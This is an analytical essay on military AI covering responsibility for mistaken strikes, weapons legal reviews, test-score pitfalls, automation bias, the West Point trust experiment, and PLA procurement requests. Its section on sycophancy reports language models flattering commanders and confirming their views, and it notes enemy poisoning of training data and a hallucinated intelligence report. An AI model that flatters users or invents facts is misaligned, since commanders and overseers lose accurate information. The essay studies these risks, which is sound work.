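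American investigations of mistaken strikes often end without a prosecution. After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 of its members but charged none with a crime. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military mistook an aid worker's car for a threat. An Air Force review blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, and the Pentagon punished nobody. People made every important decision in Kabul, so keeping a human in charge doesn't guarantee that anyone will be held accountable.

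The Americans at least published enough for outsiders to criticise these outcomes. The PLA's record is hard to compare because it has had far fewer occasions to investigate a mistaken air strike.

The lorry case would be closer to Sparrow's if the munition had retrained itself in the field. The manufacturer couldn't have tested software that didn't yet exist, and the operator might not have known it had changed. But somebody would still have decided to let a weapon alter its own target recognition in wartime. Investigators could ask that person what limits the software had and who checked them. A true responsibility gap would remain only if the limits were sensible, the checks were thorough and the munition still did something nobody could have expected.

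### Legal reviews before a weapon is used

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China joined the protocol in 1983 and Britain in 1998, so both are formally obliged to conduct these reviews. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon requires legal reviews under its own rules.

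China has publicly endorsed the purpose of Article 36 weapons reviews. In papers of 2021 and 2022, it called for weapons to comply with international humanitarian law. The 2022 paper added that the people who develop and use autonomous weapons must receive "comprehensive and systematic training", but it doesn't mention a formal legal review. The PLA may still conduct such reviews, and Article 36 doesn't require China to publish them.

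Britain and the United States publish more about their procedures for reviewing weapons than about the results. Britain's Ministry of Defence has published an account of how military lawyers carry out the reviews. The Pentagon's directives and law of war manual set out its requirements, including that a lawyer examine new munitions. Both generally withhold the reviews of particular weapons, so outsiders usually can't read what the lawyers concluded.

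A legal review can help investigators later if it states the conditions under which the weapon is lawful. If the lawyers approved the munition only for roads closed to civilian traffic and the commander used it on an open one, he would have to explain why. If the lawyers approved it for any road without seeing tests on civilian lorries, investigators should question them as well.

Software updates are a problem for this system because a munition may no longer behave as it did when the lawyers reviewed it. Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test software again after changes, so an American procurement officer who skipped the test would break a written rule. But the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created can waive requirements not set by statute. If it waived this one, the officer could truthfully say he had followed procedure, and investigators would have to ask the Board's members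 why they thought the test unnecessary.

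## Whether the weapons are reliable enough to trust

Many Chinese defence specialists have written that military AI isn't yet reliable enough to trust. Between 2020 and 2022 they worried mostly about data, sensors and testing, and more recently they have also worried about language models inventing facts. American specialists share many of these worries, but the PLA also has little experience of modern war to learn from, and its leaders have had to warn officers against fabricating training results.

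### What makes a weapon trustworthy

A weapon is trustworthy if it does what it should under the conditions in which an army will use it. For a loitering munition that hunts rocket launchers, this has five parts:

- *Accuracy in field conditions.* The munition recognises launchers in rain, smoke and darkness as well as on a clear day at the test range.
- *Robustness to deception.* An enemy can't easily fool it with inflatable dummies or false signals.
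- *Explainability.* Engineers can find out why it chose a target. They might discover that it looks for camouflage nets and ignores the vehicles underneath.
- *Secure communications.* The operator's orders get through, and the enemy can't block them or send orders of its own.
- *Predictable failure.* When something breaks, the munition does what its users expect, such as crashing in an empty field.

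Explainability differs from the other four because a weapon could work perfectly even if nobody understood how. Engineers want explanations because they can't test a weapon in every situation. For example, a munition that has learned to identify launchers by their nets will pass every test in which only the launchers have nets.

*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a common fault called brittleness, in which an AI system's performance can fall quickly when conditions differ from its training data, even in ways a person would think irrelevant. Testing can make this worse. If engineers keep adjusting a weapon until it does well at a test range in temperate Europe, it may do badly in the tropics, even if its training data included tropical scenes.

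### Why a high test score can mislead

Suppose the munition's software scans 10,000 objects in a valley, 50 of which are rocket launchers. It detects 95% of the launchers, or about 47, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,950 objects, or about 100. Only about 32% of its 147 or so alarms are therefore correct. A brigade that fired at every alarm would hit about twice as many cars, tractors and sheds as launchers.

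An overall accuracy score would hide the problem. The software classifies 99% of the objects correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would classify 99.5% correctly, missing only the 50 launchers.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how rare the targets are and on what else is in the valley:

| Situation | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test range with 500 launchers and 500 other objects | 475 | 5 | 99% |
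| Valley with 50 launchers among 10,000 objects | 47 | 100 | 32% |
| Same valley in snow, where the software flags 3% of other objects | 47 | 299 | 14% |
| Same valley, but a second sensor must agree | 45 | 1 | 98% |

The last row assumes that the second sensor is as good as the first and makes its mistakes on different objects. The second sensor would help much less if both mistook a lorry under a tarpaulin for a launcher.

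False alarms are an even bigger problem in nuclear early warning, because real attacks are so rare that almost every alarm will be false. The Jamestown Foundation reports significant debate in China about the weaknesses of using AI to process early-warning data. In April 2025 Zhang Gaosheng, a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies, described several ways AI in nuclear command systems would increase the risk of escalation. But China has a growing reason to use AI in early warning, because a force that plans to launch on warning has only minutes to interpret the data.

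### What Chinese specialists doubted in 2020–2022

The most detailed record of Chinese doubts is CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick. In the Lawfare podcast *What China Thinks of Military AI with Sam Bresnick* (McBrien, Bresnick and Patja, 2024), he explains that he had kept hearing in Washington that China was overtaking the United States in military AI and cared less about the risks. For the report, he read 130 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, defence industry researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had authors with different or unknown affiliations.

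Most authors thought China was behind the United States. Three scholars worried that AI's lack of explainability limits the technology's development, creates hidden dangers, and makes AI risky in nuclear command. Others doubted whether people could fully control AI systems or predict what they would do.

Some Chinese writers on military AI said that sensors struggle to tell warships from civilian ships in crowded waters, and that camouflage and decoys can fool the sensors. Others worried that an enemy could contaminate the data used to train a system, or enter a network undetected. Several pointed out that jamming cuts the links between drones and their operators, and some proposed making the drones more autonomous as a solution.

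Many authors feared that untrustworthy AI could start or escalate a war, or attack civilians and friendly troops. They also objected on practical grounds that soldiers who didn't trust a system would use it badly or refuse to use it. They still generally wanted China to develop the technology because they thought it offered the PLA its best chance of overtaking the American military.

The study can't show how common these doubts were. Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, and many of his search terms paired AI with words such as "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which probably turned up more authors interested in risk. He also counted some recommendations as evidence of weakness, because authors who openly criticise the PLA may damage their careers. That is reasonable, but people also recommend improvements when they want funding. One author who called Chinese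 sensors inferior, for example, was vice chairman of a sensor industry alliance and asked the government to fund sensor companies.

Some of the complaints are now out of date. The papers described AI as "weak", suited to narrow tasks and poor at abstract concepts. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the last weeks of the period, and language models have since become far better at abstract questions.

### Data from an army at peace

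The PLA has almost no modern combat data because it has not fought a major war in decades. Researchers at CSET wrote that it relies partly on data from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of battle. Specialists at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some of the PLA's data is kept on paper and seldom digitised. Even combat data would be hard to use, because someone has to label it. If a missile hits a shape under a net and the army never recovers the wreck, nobody can be sure whether the software identified the target correctly.

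The United States has fought much more often than China, but its advantage in training data is smaller than this suggests, because footage of pickup trucks in Afghanistan won't train software to recognise Chinese destroyers through heavy jamming.

Wang and colleagues found that PLA researchers were still complaining in 2024 and 2025 articles about a shortage of data, especially for air combat and underwater operations. The researchers proposed collecting more data, designing algorithms that need less of it, and filling the gaps with synthetic data, such as computer-generated images.

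Chinese researchers have warned that training on synthetic data can cause "model collapse", according to Meta-Defense's *Defense AI Models at Risk of Collapse According to Chinese Researchers* (2026). This happens when engineers repeatedly retrain a model on its own output, which becomes more uniform and more biased with each generation. Images from a good simulator carry less of this risk because they are based on measurements and physics. But a simulator can depict only what its designers know about, so it won't prepare the software for an enemy decoy they have never seen.

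False reports are harder to fix. Suppose a brigade fires 20 missiles in an exercise, hits with 12 and reports 18. A planning program that learns from the report will estimate a 90% hit rate and recommend firing ten missiles to get nine hits. At the true rate of 60%, ten missiles would get only six hits, and the commander would need 15 to get nine.

Lim argues that the purges make false reports more likely because frightened officers tell their superiors what they want to hear. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules that warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". The term "data fabrication" appeared six times in PLA Daily in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026, but the increase may reflect the new rules rather than more lying.

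Lim counted about 340 PLA Daily articles since 2018 that link AI to the quality or management of data. Some warn that a model with skewed training data may direct fire at secondary targets, or score well in evaluations despite having little real ability. But he found none that connects officers' incentive to lie with the data that military AI will use. The writers may not have noticed the connection, or may not be free to publish it.

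Lim thinks false reports mainly threaten decision-support systems, which use records of readiness, supplies and personnel. He considers systems that learn from sensors, such as targeting software, much safer. That is broadly right, since sensor data doesn't come from officers trying to please their superiors. But people still label the images and record whether the weapon hit, so a dishonest exercise report could corrupt targeting software too.

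Officers lie to their superiors in the US Army too. In 2015 Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College described officers who routinely certified training that their soldiers hadn't done. Wong and Gerras could publish this under their own names, but a PLA officer probably couldn't openly blame Xi's purges for false reports.

### Language models that invent facts

The newest Chinese worries concern software whose errors sound plausible. In June 2026 Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer linked to the institute that designed China's J-20 stealth fighter, published a paper on how language models could mislead aircraft designers. He warned that a model could invent a radar's range, a foreign fighter's top speed or an entire enemy base, according to *Savaşları bir anda tersine çevirecek hata tespit edildi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü. Designers who believed a false radar frequency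 might shape a stealth aircraft to evade the wrong radar.

MiGFlug's *China's J-36 Designers Warn Against AI Hallucinations in Combat* (2026) names the journal, which the state arms maker Norinco runs. Second-hand accounts of Chinese technical papers need some caution. In January 2024 a Hong Kong newspaper reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to Baidu's language model, and Baidu's shares fell 11.5% in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024) argues that the newspaper had completely misread the paper.

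Zhang suggests restricting models to reliable military data, building databases people can use to check the models' answers, writing clearer instructions and having different AI systems check one another for errors. Cross-checking works only if the systems make different mistakes. Chinese military researchers have trained their own systems on the output of American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, as reported by MyJoyOnline. Two Chinese models that learned from the same American one could repeat the same error and appear to confirm it.

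Other PLA writers share Zhang's concern. Many of the researchers whom Wang and colleagues read worry that AI will invent answers, and some fear it will make mistakes so unlike human ones that users won't think to look for them. Others expect enemies to feed the PLA's systems fake signals, maps and videos. Liu reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that PLA Daily has also warned about models that alter facts to suit their users' biases.

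Research into military uses has continued despite these warnings. In *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology*, Gao, Shen and colleagues (2024) identified typical missions for large models and the obstacles to using them. They are engineers at the university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force.

Political control may also introduce errors. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, warns that Chinese intelligence analysis could become less objective if analysts use models built to conform to Party ideology. For example, a model trained on approved texts might underestimate how hard people in Taiwan would resist an invasion. Wang and colleagues found no PLA articles specifically about making AI "politically reliable", perhaps because the PLA assumes that its systems already are.

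The American military has had similar trouble. In spring 2026 it received a false report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. It made plans to intercept the ship, according to four sources interviewed by CNN and cited in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* (2026) attributes the false report to AI. *Trust But Verify*, a US Air Force paper comparing language models for military decisions, finds that none is perfect, though some suit particular missions better than others.

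### Testing rules in China, the United States and Britain

Chinese specialists cited by CSET thought that the PLA had barely begun to test AI properly. They complained of missing standards, high costs and tests that might be dangerous, and said that no one can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it may face. Some wanted manufacturers to test each drone alone and then as part of a swarm, because drones that work properly on their own may fail when they operate together. Others described Chinese combat systems as developing in "scattered and chaotic conditions", which makes it harder for one company's drone to work with another's radar.

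New general regulations on PLA equipment took effect in February 2022. They set out a sequence of performance tests, trials under realistic combat conditions and checks after the equipment enters service. Many of CSET's articles probably predate the regulations, so the complaints in them may not describe current practice. Researchers at a PLA army institute have since proposed a way to assess how vulnerable its AI systems are, according to Wang and colleagues. No public evidence shows how strictly the PLA applies the regulations to AI, or whether it has ever rejected an AI weapon after a test.

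American rules are easier to examine. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons and retesting after changes. In 1983 Congress created an independent Pentagon testing office, and major weapons programmes can't enter full production until it has reported on how they performed in realistic trials. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, so a general who wants a weapon can't easily hide poor test results.

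The Trump administration has weakened this system. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. His Barrier Removal Board could weaken the system further. The board can't waive the rule on full production, which is set by law, but many drones and software projects may be too small for that rule to apply.

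British defence standards generally require a contractor to produce a safety case, a document that uses test results and other evidence to argue that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. JSP 936 adds requirements for AI. In the valley example, a safety case based on tests at a range with equal numbers of launchers and other objects should fail because the range doesn't resemble the valley, but this depends on the reader noticing the difference.

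Rules and offices don't solve the technical problem in any of these countries. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that current certification procedures, which governments designed for conventional weapons, offer little guidance on how to measure AI. A shell that passed its tests last year will probably behave the same way this year, but software may perform worse as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. The United States and Britain still have an advantage over China because outsiders can read and criticise many of their rules, though that doesn't prove their weapons work better.

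### Would an authoritarian state accept less reliable weapons?

Some American officials and analysts expect China to field AI weapons before they are ready. They reason that an authoritarian government has less to fear from newspapers, courts and voters if a weapon kills the wrong people, and that China wants to catch up. Bresnick asked people in Washington for evidence that China would cut corners on testing, and says nobody could point him to an official document or authoritative scholarship.

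Newer evidence shows that China is in a hurry, but not that it is indifferent to failure. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes China's "embrace of prototyping and rapid acquisition timelines". A hurried programme may skip tests, but building prototypes early can expose faults while they are cheap to fix. CSET treats China's speed as a reason for Washington to reform its own purchasing. Hegseth is in a hurry too, so haste doesn't distinguish authoritarian states from democracies.

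Any army has strong reasons to prevent failures that could lose it a battle, such as a missile missing enemy launchers or hitting friendly troops, and a government that depends on its army can't be indifferent to them. It has less reason to prevent false alarms that kill civilians, because these mainly harm other people. An army that cared little about such deaths could set the munition's software to flag anything suspicious. The software might then detect 99% of the launchers but wrongly flag 5% of the other objects, raising about 547 alarms, of which only 9% would be correct.

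Ammunition limits how far an army can go in this direction. Few generals would spend nearly 500 expensive missiles on tractors and sheds. The waste would matter much less with cheap drones, so only law, conscience or fear of the consequences would hold a general back. These restraints are probably weaker where nobody can publicly investigate a strike, though the Kunduz and Kabul cases show that a public investigation may not lead to prosecution.

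The evidence better supports the worry that China's leaders might field unreliable weapons without knowing it. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and the state took so much grain that millions of people starved. Leaders have good reason to reject software if they know its alarms are wrong two times out of three, but they might buy it if they hear only that it detects 95% of launchers.

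## When operators and commanders should believe the machine

An operator should rely on a machine as much as its record in similar conditions justifies. PLA Daily has complained that some units trust their new equipment too little and warned that commanders may trust AI too much. An American experiment suggests that military training makes people less likely to follow bad advice from a machine. But checking the advice properly takes time, and armies buy the software largely to save time.

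### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust is a person's attitude towards it. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) explains the difference to American weapons testers, who have usually concentrated on the machine. Testers also need to know about the users, because soldiers can ignore a good system and believe a bad one.

Trust is calibrated when a person's reliance on a system matches how reliable the system is. In the valley from the previous section, only about a third of the software's alarms were correct, compared with 99% at the test range. An operator there could go wrong in two ways or get it right:

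- *Overtrust.* She trained at the range, so she fires at every alarm in the valley and hits two tractors or sheds for every rocket launcher.
- *Undertrust.* The brigade adds a second sensor, and 98% of the alarms on which both sensors agree are now correct. After a week of false alarms she ignores these too, and a launcher she could have destroyed shells her own side.
- *Calibrated trust.* She fires when both sensors agree, and studies the picture herself when only one of them raises an alarm.

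An operator has to know when the software tends to fail, not just how often. If she knows only that a third of its alarms are correct, she will either waste missiles on false alarms or let launchers escape.

Undertrust can kill civilians as well. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

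### Why a human check may add little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that should raise doubt. It can make a person act on a false alarm, or do nothing about a real danger because no alarm has sounded.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Both cases had a human in the loop, because the operators had the final decision to fire. They believed radar systems that had mistaken friendly aircraft for missiles. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Army investigators found that the Patriot community had a culture of "trusting the system without question".

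An operator's judgment is a useful check on a machine's only if it is partly independent of it. Like the fighter pilot in Sparrow's example, a Patriot operator who sees only a symbol on a screen has little to check it against. He also has seconds to decide, and he may expect more blame for letting a real missile through than for following the system.

More reliable software can make the bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If software makes one mistake in 500 proposals and an operator sees ten proposals a day, she will see a mistake about every 50 days, and by then she may well have stopped looking for them.

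The more accurate system is still safer. If she misses every mistake, it causes only one wrong strike in 500 proposals. A system that is wrong one time in ten would cause ten wrong strikes in the same 500, even if she stayed alert and caught four mistakes out of five. But the army shouldn't count her as a second safeguard on the more accurate system.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in an experiment by Kahn and colleagues. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice and could keep or change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was correct.

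The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in five practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice in the easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
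| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. They were also less inclined to think that AI is more accurate than people, though they were more excited about the technology.

Training is only one possible explanation. The cadets were much better at the task, while the public did barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for the practice scores and still found a difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. By 2025 the cadets had also had more than two years to watch chatbots make mistakes.

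The study gives weaker evidence about undertrust. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and they write that they looked at cases in which the AI contradicted the participant. But their total of 1,592 trials for the public is about what they would get by counting every easier round with AI advice. Many of these "rejections" therefore probably came from people who were already right and had no reason to switch.

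The public sample came from a larger experiment on 9,000 adults, which Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) describes. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. The participants included city dwellers in China, but they were civilians. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them more confident without making them better judges of the software.

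### What Chinese writers say about trust

Chinese experiments on soldiers' trust in AI are hard to find in public, so there is no PLA result to compare with West Point's. The available Chinese research is mostly theoretical. *新型人机关系下的人机双向信任* (Xie and Zhou, 2025) reviews the field and proposes a model of trust between people and machines. Xie and Zhou work at Beihang University, which has close ties to the defence industry, but their paper is about human-machine teams in general.

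They divide trust into a person's general disposition to trust, the trust the person perceives in a particular exchange, and the trust the person shows by acting. They also treat trust as mutual, so the machine estimates how far it can rely on the person. For example, a targeting program might detect that its operator has approved 30 targets in 30 seconds and slow down. This could reduce automation bias, but a commander would want to know whether the program could also slow down when he had good reason to hurry.

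Wang and Liu, who work at a college of Marxism in Xi'an, argue in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?* that trust in AI is really reliance based on expected performance. People don't understand the system and project feelings onto it, so relying on it can give them a false sense of security. Wang and Liu want to base trust on human control and clear responsibility instead. Clear responsibility gives an operator a motive to check an alarm, but she still needs evidence about whether the alarm is correct.

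PLA writers have described a lack of trust in AI more often than one might expect from an army so interested in it. In August 2025, researchers from the Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department published a review of military AI. According to Colville's *The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, they described inertia in a traditional military and a "trust crisis" that exists because nobody can see how the systems reach their decisions.

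On 18 May 2026 PLA Daily complained that some units didn't trust their new systems. According to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, PLA Daily wrote that some units treated the equipment like treasure and kept it in storage. It blamed poor technical training and urged commanders to use the equipment boldly. It didn't name the units or estimate how many there were. Some may have been afraid of breaking something expensive, which would look like distrust from the outside.

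### A machine that agrees with the commander

Three weeks later, on 9 June, PLA Daily warned of the opposite danger. Liu reports that the newspaper called AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, a "severe threat" to military operations.

Companies train language models partly by asking people to rate the models' answers. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so the models learn to agree. PLA Daily argued that this could enclose users in "information cocoons", in which the model confirms what they already believe and leaves out the alternatives.

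Suppose a commander expects the enemy to land on a northern beach and asks a model to assess the evidence for this. The model gives him six good reasons and leaves out the fuel convoys moving south. He shares the assessment with his staff, who put similar questions to the same model and get similar answers. By evening, his guess has led to a dozen documents at headquarters that predict a northern landing.

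Suppose the commander is 70% sure the attack will come at the northern beach. If an independent analyst who is right 80% of the time agrees with him, the commander can reasonably become about 90% sure. A model that would have agreed with him whichever beach he named gives him no information, so he should remain 70% sure. If he treats the model like the analyst, he may move his last reserves away from the southern beach.

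Sycophancy is especially dangerous in combination with automation bias, because the commander defers to a machine whose output is biased toward his own views. The usual remedy for automation bias is a confident officer with views of his own, but he may make sycophancy worse by giving the model more opinions to repeat.

AGC Communication News' *CINA. Allarmi sulla IA Sicofante in teatro di combattimento* gives the fullest account of PLA Daily's remedies. The newspaper says developers should train models not to flatter and test whether they stay factual under pressure. A model that supports command decisions should state its main assumptions, the evidence against its conclusion, other possible scenarios and the risks. Headquarters should routinely compare several models, run war games against an opponent and keep people in charge of the results.

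These are proposals in a newspaper, not regulations. The requirement to state the evidence against a conclusion is the most useful, because it would have brought the fuel convoys to the commander's attention. A model could still satisfy it with a few weak objections. Staff could also ask the model where the enemy will land without telling it what the commander thinks, which is easier.

Western researchers also worry about sycophantic military AI. Kwik's *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) examined the problem a year before PLA Daily did. The Asser Institute in The Hague, where Kwik works, summarises his solution as better design and better training, which is close to PLA Daily's. The institute also mentions that the Dutch army is developing its own language model for operators in wartime.

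### What checking costs

In April 2026 PLA Daily drew lessons from the American war against Iran and told the army that rapidly adopting AI for combat was "inevitable" and necessary to gain an advantage, according to the South China Morning Post. Kahn and colleagues write that the Americans' Maven software can give commanders in minutes what used to take hours or days. In earlier use, 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Those 20 people can't check as much as 2,000 did, so an army that insists on equally thorough checks will lose much of the saving in time and staff.

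Suppose software proposes 60 targets an hour, six of which are wrong, and one officer reviews them. Assume that she never rejects a correct target, and that she catches half the mistakes if she spends one minute on each target and five in six if she spends three.

| Procedure | Targets reviewed in an hour | Correct strikes | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything at a glance | 60 | 54 | 6 |
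| Look at each for one minute | 60 | 54 | 3 |
| Look at each for three minutes | 20 | 18 | About 0.3 |
| Three minutes for the 15 the software doubts, a glance at the rest | 60 | 54 | About 1.8 |

The three-minute check prevents nearly all the wrong strikes but also two thirds of the correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the target. A commander with rockets landing on his troops may accept the one-minute check, but a commander choosing buildings to bomb next week has no excuse for it.

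The last procedure keeps the speed and avoids most of the mistakes, but only if the software can identify the targets it is likely to get wrong. The table's figures depend on five of the six mistakes being among the 15 doubtful targets. If the mistakes are spread evenly across all the targets, this procedure leaves nearly five wrong strikes, which is worse than looking at every target for a minute.

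### Ways to improve calibration

Some experimental evidence supports the use of stated confidence. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between them. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets couldn't judge from the description whether the advice was correct. They were right to take testing seriously, but doing so didn't help them in this experiment. A manufacturer that exaggerated its tests could mislead such officers more easily than it could mislead the public.

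AI explanations have a mixed record. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs make users think critically and verify the answer. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. A targeting screen that reads "camouflage net, 94%" may reassure an operator without helping her. Showing her the picture and asking what is under the net before giving the system's answer would be more useful, though it would take longer.

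Training with known failures takes up no time in battle. In a 2008 laboratory experiment with 24 people, the psychologists Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some trainees to rare failures of a program that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Those trainees later checked the program's advice more thoroughly, though they still risked following a false diagnosis. The experiment was small and didn't involve war, but an army could easily copy the method by hiding a few wrong targets in every exercise.

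The case for PLA Daily's proposal to compare several models is mainly that they will rarely all be wrong at once. If two models are each wrong in one case out of 20 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong in only one case out of 400. But models that learned from the same source may make the same mistakes, so an army would have to measure how often its models fail together before it relied on their agreement.

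Unlike the other methods, limits on use don't depend on an alert operator. An army can forbid using the software in snow until someone has tested it there, or make it stop proposing targets when the operator falls behind. There is little experimental evidence for such limits, but a limit the software enforces will work even if the operator is exhausted. The drawback is that the commander may lose the software when he needs it most.

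In 2023 the Pentagon set up a Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation, and an Army laboratory began developing standards for testing soldiers' trust in AI-enabled weapons, according to Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, argues that armies should judge how well people and machines work together, not only how reliable the model is. For the officer with 60 targets, this would mean counting the wrong strikes that she and the software together fail to prevent.

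### Whether political obedience makes overtrust likelier

An army that rewards obedience may trust its machines too much. If Xi has called for intelligentization and a general has approved the software, an officer who rejects its recommendation may appear to be criticising both men. If he follows it and the attack fails, he can say he used the approved system. Staff who are used to agreeing with the commander are also less likely to notice that the model's output always supports his view.

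Purges may deprive officers of the experience they need to judge how much to trust the software. Lim cites another analyst, Rob Pierce, who predicts that fear of visible failure will lead PLA units to hold scripted exercises. In such exercises, launchers would be placed where the software is sure to find them, so its operators would not see it fail before they go to war.

But fear can also make officers avoid the machine. PLA Daily insists that the commander bears responsibility for the result, so he takes a personal risk whenever he relies on software he can't explain. He may leave a drone in storage so that it can't crash in front of an inspector. An officer who owes his position to the old way of planning might also praise AI in meetings but keep using paper maps.

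The evidence from inside the PLA is slightly stronger for undertrust than for overtrust. PLA Daily's May complaint described what units were already doing, while its June warning was mostly about what might happen as the army adopts more generative AI. The two articles also concern different people and equipment, so a brigade could leave its drones in storage while the headquarters above it relied too heavily on a language model.

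The Patriot crews served a democracy and still overtrusted their weapon, so overtrust doesn't require obedience to a party. Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026) cites the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Challenger disaster as examples of American leaders and organisations suppressing criticism, and warns that AI could reinforce the habit. American officers can usually criticise a weapon with less risk to their careers than Chinese officers can, but a lieutenant with eight seconds to decide has no time to argue with his superiors.

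Researchers could test the effect of obedience by repeating the West Point experiment in China and the United States and telling half the cadets that a senior officer had endorsed the software. If the endorsement made only the Chinese cadets much more likely to follow wrong advice, political culture would be a likely cause. If it had that effect on both groups, military rank would be the more probable cause.

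## What China builds and buys, and what it shows about the stated limits

China is buying and displaying weapons that seem able to find and attack targets with little human help, and none of them clearly breaks the limits its diplomats have proposed. But those limits are loose, and outsiders can't tell from tenders, television footage and air shows whether a weapon needs a person's approval to fire. They have the same difficulty with American weapons.

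### What the PLA asked companies for

For *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and its researchers read a large subset by hand. In these notices, a military unit describes something it wants and invites companies to bid. The report concentrates on command, sensing and communications, and leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later papers. The requests included:

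- *Decision support.* Software to predict the course of political events from news and social media, and to help commanders plan a response.
- *Targeting.* Programs to recognise ships, submarines and camouflaged soldiers, and to help missiles tell targets from background clutter.
- *Swarms.* A system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles, and data links for swarms that mix different machines.
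- *Robots.* Robotic dogs for observation and surveillance.

In the essay that QOSHE reposted, the same researchers add that the PLA is developing swarms that can identify, track and jointly attack an enemy. The PLA has also asked for hardware and software for humanoid robots.

CSET describes no request that specifies human approval before an attack, an explanation of the AI's choices or a way to stop the weapon. It also describes no request for a weapon that attacks without approval. The closest to a requirement for human judgment is a request for displays that help operators make informed decisions, but it concerns computer network security.

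This omission probably has an innocent explanation. American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its position, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the timing, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting requests concern the first three steps, and a few concern damage assessment. Human approval belongs to the fourth and fifth steps, which the requests rarely cover, so a company that sells ship-recognition software may never learn who will decide to fire.

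CSET was also looking for capabilities rather than safeguards, so a request might contain a clause on human approval that the report doesn't mention. The requests are no longer online, so this is hard to check. The dataset excludes classified documents, and CSET found no requests for major weapons systems, where a rule on firing would matter most.

The PLA can set precise standards when it wants to. In some requests for security cameras, it required an "erroneous capture rate" below one in ten million. CSET reports no comparable limit on errors for targeting software. This difference doesn't prove carelessness, because a camera at a barracks gate is much easier to test than a missile's sensor, but it is worth checking whether any targeting request that becomes public sets an error limit.

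Some PLA-linked research comes closer to attack without approval. CSET's *Machines in the Alleyways* summarises an article in The Diplomat about research on lethal, autonomous drone swarms that would fight in cities, particularly in Taiwan, with "minimal human oversight". This evidence is indirect and concerns research rather than purchases. "Minimal" oversight could also mean that a commander chooses the district and the type of target, which is still human control, though weak in a crowded city.

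### Four systems on display

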